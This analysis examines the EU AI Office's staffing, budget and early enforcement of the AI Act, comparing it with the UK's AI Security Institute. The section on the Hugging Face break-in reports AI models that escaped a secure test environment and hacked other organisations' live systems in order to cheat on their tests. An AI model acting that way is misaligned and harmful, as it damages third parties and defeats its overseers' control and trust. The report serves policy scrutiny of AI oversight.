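AISI also has more money. Its funding for one year, about €75 million, is larger than the Office's entire €46.5 million. The budgets in the table are hard to compare exactly because Transformer did not say which years the Office's figure covered. In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for AISI, without saying over what period (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

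Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, told Transformer that its founders had deliberately freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy so it could work like a start-up within government. This was easier for AISI, a research body with no AI law to enforce, than it would be for the AI Office, whose decisions companies can challenge in court. A British minister who was asked in October 2025 whether AISI would receive binding regulatory functions replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Narayan said a year later that the government would "legislate wherever necessary".

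AISI's lack of legal powers may even have helped it recruit. Euronews (2026) reported in July that OpenAI and Anthropic have preferred to have AISI evaluate their models because it cannot regulate them. AISI can therefore offer specialists early access to unreleased models, which it advertises as a job benefit. According to Thurnherr and colleagues, AISI had evaluated 16 models by March 2025, while the AI Office had not carried out any technical evaluations. Researchers who wanted to test the newest systems had a good reason to choose AISI. This advantage may shrink, because the Office has been able to demand access to models since August 2026.

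## Does the Office have enough people to enforce the rules against the largest AI developers?

The Office has enough people to question the largest developers, and it began to do so in August 2026. It is much less clear that it could test several of their models in depth at the same time. Units A.2 and A.3 had 71 people that month, while critics have called for 160 enforcement staff in one case and more than 200 in another. Both demands rest on rough reasoning, and more staff would not solve every problem the critics raise.

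### The demands for 200 and 160 staff

In December 2024, Voss made an early call for A.2 and A.3 to have over 200 staff by the end of 2025. He took the number from the team that enforces the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Virkkunen had promised that this team would reach 200 people by the same date, and Voss wanted the Commission to show "the same ambition" for AI. He also pointed out that the British institute already had over 150 staff, although it had no AI law to implement.

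Voss argued that most of the new staff should work on the most advanced models, because the Office needs expertise in every systemic risk, the market and the law, and must keep up with the technology. He saw signs that the existing team was overstretched. Only a small group was working on the code of practice for general-purpose AI models, companies had waited months for a template for reporting their training content, and the Commission had opened its consultation on prohibited AI practices just three months before the prohibitions took effect.

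The DSA team is a reasonable comparison, since in both cases the Commission supervises large technology companies directly and can fine them. But Voss did not estimate how many investigations or model tests 200 people would allow. The number needed could be higher, because testing a frontier model takes specialised technical work that platform supervision mostly does not, or lower, because the strictest AI duties apply only to the developers of the most capable models. In August 2026 the two units had about a third of the staff he had wanted by the end of 2025.

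The figure of 160 comes from a report by the think tank Pour Demain. Christoph wrote in May 2026 that the report found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate for the enforcement demands it will face and recommended at least 160 people for GPAI supervision by 2030. That suggests the figure is based on an estimate of future workload, whereas Voss drew a comparison with another team. Christoph did not break the number down by task, so it is hard to judge whether 160 is a minimum or a comfortable size.

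Four months later, eight AI safety think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission in an open letter for 160 staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech article of 8 September. Pour Demain had recommended the same number by the same year, so the letter probably repeats that recommendation and is unlikely to be an independent estimate. It does show that the demand has wider support.

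| Date | Critic | Demand | What it covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Voss | Over 200 by the end of 2025 | A.2 and A.3 | Planned size of the DSA team |
| By May 2026 | Pour Demain, cited by Christoph | At least 160 by 2030 | GPAI supervision | Expected enforcement work |
| By 8 September 2026 | Eight think tanks, reported by AI Founders | 160 by 2030 | Enforcement staff | Probably Pour Demain's report |
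| Autumn 2026 | Voss, reported by Uuk | No number | Enforcement in general | AI hacking incidents of the summer |

AI Founders compared the target of 160 with a team of 36. It argued that enforcement by so few officials would be selective and depend on complaints, and that systematic enforcement would become realistic once the team reached even half the target. But the figure of 36 leaves out the staff of A.2. Including them brings the total to 71, which is only nine short of half the target and 89 short of the whole.

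Based on Voss's count for December 2024, the two units grew by about two people a month up to August 2026. At that pace, they would reach the full target of 160 in early 2030. The posts expected for 2027 would put them ahead of schedule, but if these are the omnibus posts, few of the recruits might work on GPAI models.

Transformer warned in autumn 2025 that "even an office of 160 total staff" might be too small, and cited Voss's demand for 200. That 160 was the expected size of the whole Office, while Pour Demain wants 160 people for GPAI supervision alone.

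By autumn 2026 Voss was criticising the Commission's working methods as well as staff numbers. He told a POLITICO podcast that those methods did not suit such fast-changing technology and that enforcement of the AI Act was "not on the level" he would like, according to Uuk's summary of a report by POLITICO's Pieter Haeck and Anne McElvoy. Voss belongs to the same German party as the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and POLITICO described him as her ally, so this was more than routine criticism from the opposition.

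### The Commission's defence

Müller had also asked Virkkunen whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. According to Pisonero Hernández, Virkkunen cited the technical backgrounds of the AI Safety unit's staff, outside support and the powers that were about to take effect. From August, she said, companies would have to answer requests for information and, where necessary, give access to their models.

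Virkkunen's answer is a fair reply to the suggestion that the Office consists of lawyers who cannot read a safety report. If most of just over 40 people have technical training, the unit has at least 21 such specialists. They are strongest in cybersecurity, where the most serious incidents of 2026 occurred. Cybersecurity expertise is less help with biological weapons or harmful manipulation, which the unit also has to assess. Virkkunen did not say how many models these people could examine in a year, so her answer does not show whether there are enough of them.

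The Commission can also draw on three kinds of outside help. The largest group is the Scientific Panel, whose 60 experts could add knowledge that the staff lack when they evaluate models. However, 60 advisers are not equivalent to 60 full-time employees, and each alert they raise gives the Office's staff more work. Christoph also warned that the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models is even smaller than the Office's team.

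The Office has also turned to contractors. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reported a tender worth €9.08 million, in six lots, for technical assistance in monitoring compliance and assessing the risks of GPAI models. That is about a fifth of the €46.5 million in funding that Transformer reported for the Office. Contractors can build tests and track particular risks, which would otherwise take up much of the AI Safety unit's time. Office staff still have to define the work, check the results and decide what they mean for a particular company.

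ENISA can help with cybersecurity risks. Anthropic's offer to give it access to Mythos was useful because it let a European body look at a model with strong hacking abilities before the Office could demand access. But the offer was voluntary, and the AI Act gives the Commission, not ENISA, the power to demand access.

Outsiders can therefore do much of the testing, but only the Commission can decide to open a case, demand documents, order a developer to change or withdraw a model, or impose a fine. Its staff have to prepare those decisions carefully enough to survive a challenge in court, and a company with a large legal department can contest every step. Outside experts reduce the AI Safety unit's workload more than A.2's, yet most public criticism concerns the AI Safety unit.

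Other Commission staff share some of the work. The Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the DSA, so the DSA enforcement team also oversees it. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, whose analysis Uuk summarised, regards the DSA as the main framework for risks from ChatGPT's design and use, such as those to elections and minors. The DSA does not regulate how developers build or train their models, so the AI Office remains responsible for that. Böswald recommended that the two teams connect their risk assessments, which suggests they had not fully done so.

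### The first requests for information

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its new powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). Forkast, a news website, gives the date as 29 August. The earlier date is more credible because Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers in the EU, so he was close to the process, and because 29 August was a Saturday.

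According to Forkast, the requests went to more than 30 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and covered two areas: safety and security, and copyright and transparency. The AI Safety unit and the lawyers in A.2 divide their work in roughly the same way. If Forkast's count of providers is right, the two units have little more than two people for each provider, and those people also have to enforce the Act's prohibitions and work with national authorities.

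The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler found them less simple than the title suggests. In his reading, the Office now expects providers to have already checked whether their models count as GPAI models and whether they pose systemic risk, drafted the required documentation and appointed a representative. It also expects them to have signed the code of practice or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, which include testing their models, reducing the risks and reporting serious incidents.

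Mätzler described the Office's approach before August as very cooperative, and one of his headings on the requests is "The AI Office has done its homework". This is better evidence of competence than the Commission's own statements, because he advises the companies under supervision. But it concerns the quality of the questions, and checking 30 companies' answers takes far more work than sending them all the same questions.

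Christoph wrote that in the first months the Office could either send routine requests to many providers or wait for a specific failure and react to it. It chose the first, more demanding option when it sent requests to more than 30 providers at once. It can still save effort by concentrating on certain companies, since the Commission says in its guidelines that it will place more trust in those that signed the code of practice and ask more questions of those that did not. When Christoph wrote, Meta was the most prominent developer that had not signed.

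In mid-October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) shifted attention from the routine requests to the safety incidents at AI companies. The Commission then sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Maximilian Henning of the news service Rapporteur described the questions, and Uuk summarised them on 24 November. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

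As of early December 2026, the Commission had announced no model evaluations under Article 92 and no compulsory measures or fines against GPAI providers. Four months is too short for this to prove a lack of staff. The Commission's DSA enforcement started similarly, even with a larger team that could draw on years of experience in competition law. According to Christoph, that team opened formal proceedings against X within months of the rules taking effect in August 2023, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, but none of these cases led to a fine in the first year.

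A formal case against a developer would be a better early sign than a fine. The DSA team had opened one at a comparable stage, but the AI Office has not publicly done so. The jobs the Office is now recruiting for only become available during 2027, so Forkast cannot be right that the recruitment is preparation for a wave of enforcement in the last quarter of 2026. The existing staff will have to handle the answers to the first requests.

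### The Hugging Face break-in

The best-known incident of 2026 happened just before the powers took effect. OpenAI confirmed in July that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment, Stan reported. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in third-party software to reach the internet, then hacked into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The models did this to cheat on the test they were taking. On 31 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, according to Fortune (2026).

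The Office could not have compelled OpenAI to do anything before 2 August, even with a team of 200. Critics have used the case as evidence that the Office is too weak, but most of that weakness had nothing to do with staff.

The AI Act also limits enforcement. According to Uuk's summary of a New York Times article by Adam Satariano and Cecilia Kang, it is unclear whether the Act covers the break-in, because it generally exempts testing done before a model's release. The legislators wanted to leave research unregulated until it led to a product for the market, and they did not plan for a test that harms another company while the test is still running.

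How far the exemption protects OpenAI is open to argument. The exemption, in Article 2(8) of the Act, does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI meant its test to stay in a closed environment, but the models ended up on another company's live systems. One of the models was Sol, which Stan called OpenAI's flagship. If OpenAI had already released Sol in the EU, it would be harder to argue that the Act did not apply. A court may eventually have to decide these points, and the Office needs good lawyers, rather than more testers, to argue them.

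The EU also depends on companies to tell it about such incidents. Brando Benifei, the Italian MEP who steered the AI Act through Parliament with Tudorache, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the Office, but if the exemption covered the test, OpenAI could argue that it had nothing to report. More staff in Brussels could not have seen inside OpenAI's test environment. Clearer duties to report incidents during testing would address Benifei's complaint more directly than recruitment. The whistleblower tool the Commission launched when enforcement began may also help a little.

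Staff numbers matter more for the Commission's response after the break-in. Despite the exemption, the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they have changed their safety practices, and both companies have models on the market to which the full rules apply. Yet in November, about four months after the break-in, the Commission was still asking how many incidents there had been. A larger team might have found out sooner, but the delay may equally have come from the written procedure, the companies' replies or caution among the Commission's leaders.

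Such caution is plausible. Satariano and Kang reported that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to step up regulation, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm if other countries did not follow. Satariano and Kang attributed weak enforcement partly to staff and budget constraints and partly to fears about competitiveness. The Office can prepare a case against an American developer, but the Commission's leaders have to be willing to pursue it.

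### Checking what the developers report

The strongest argument for more technical staff is that the Office needs them to check what developers say about themselves. In November 2026 The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote to the EU's heads of state and government, joined by two MEPs and several researchers, including computer scientist Stuart Russell. This letter appears to be separate from the one that asked for 160 staff. According to Uuk, they argued that the Act's most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations. They wanted the EU to be able to check those claims, for example on computing power and test results, and to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

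The Office can rely on a developer's written answers only if it can find the mistakes in them. To repeat a developer's test, it needs access to the model, computing power and people who know how test results can be misleading. It has had the right to demand access since August. The people with this expertise work in the AI Safety unit, where about 40 staff have to cover every systemic risk across all the leading developers. With help from the Scientific Panel and contractors, they could probably examine one or two models closely, but regularly checking every major release seems unfeasible because the companies release new models so often.

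Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, doubts that access is enough. Developers still decide for themselves what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a standard public taxonomy of these choices, which would make them visible without prescribing how companies should make them. This would make developers' reports easier to compare and could save a small team a good deal of time, but the Office would still need specialists to recognise bad choices.

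Martino Lena also mentions a Hungarian proposal to place EU safety teams inside the frontier developers. That would reduce the dependence on blog posts and written answers, including for incidents during testing if the teams had access to unreleased models. It would also take a lot of people, since two officials at each of five companies would occupy about a quarter of the current AI Safety unit.
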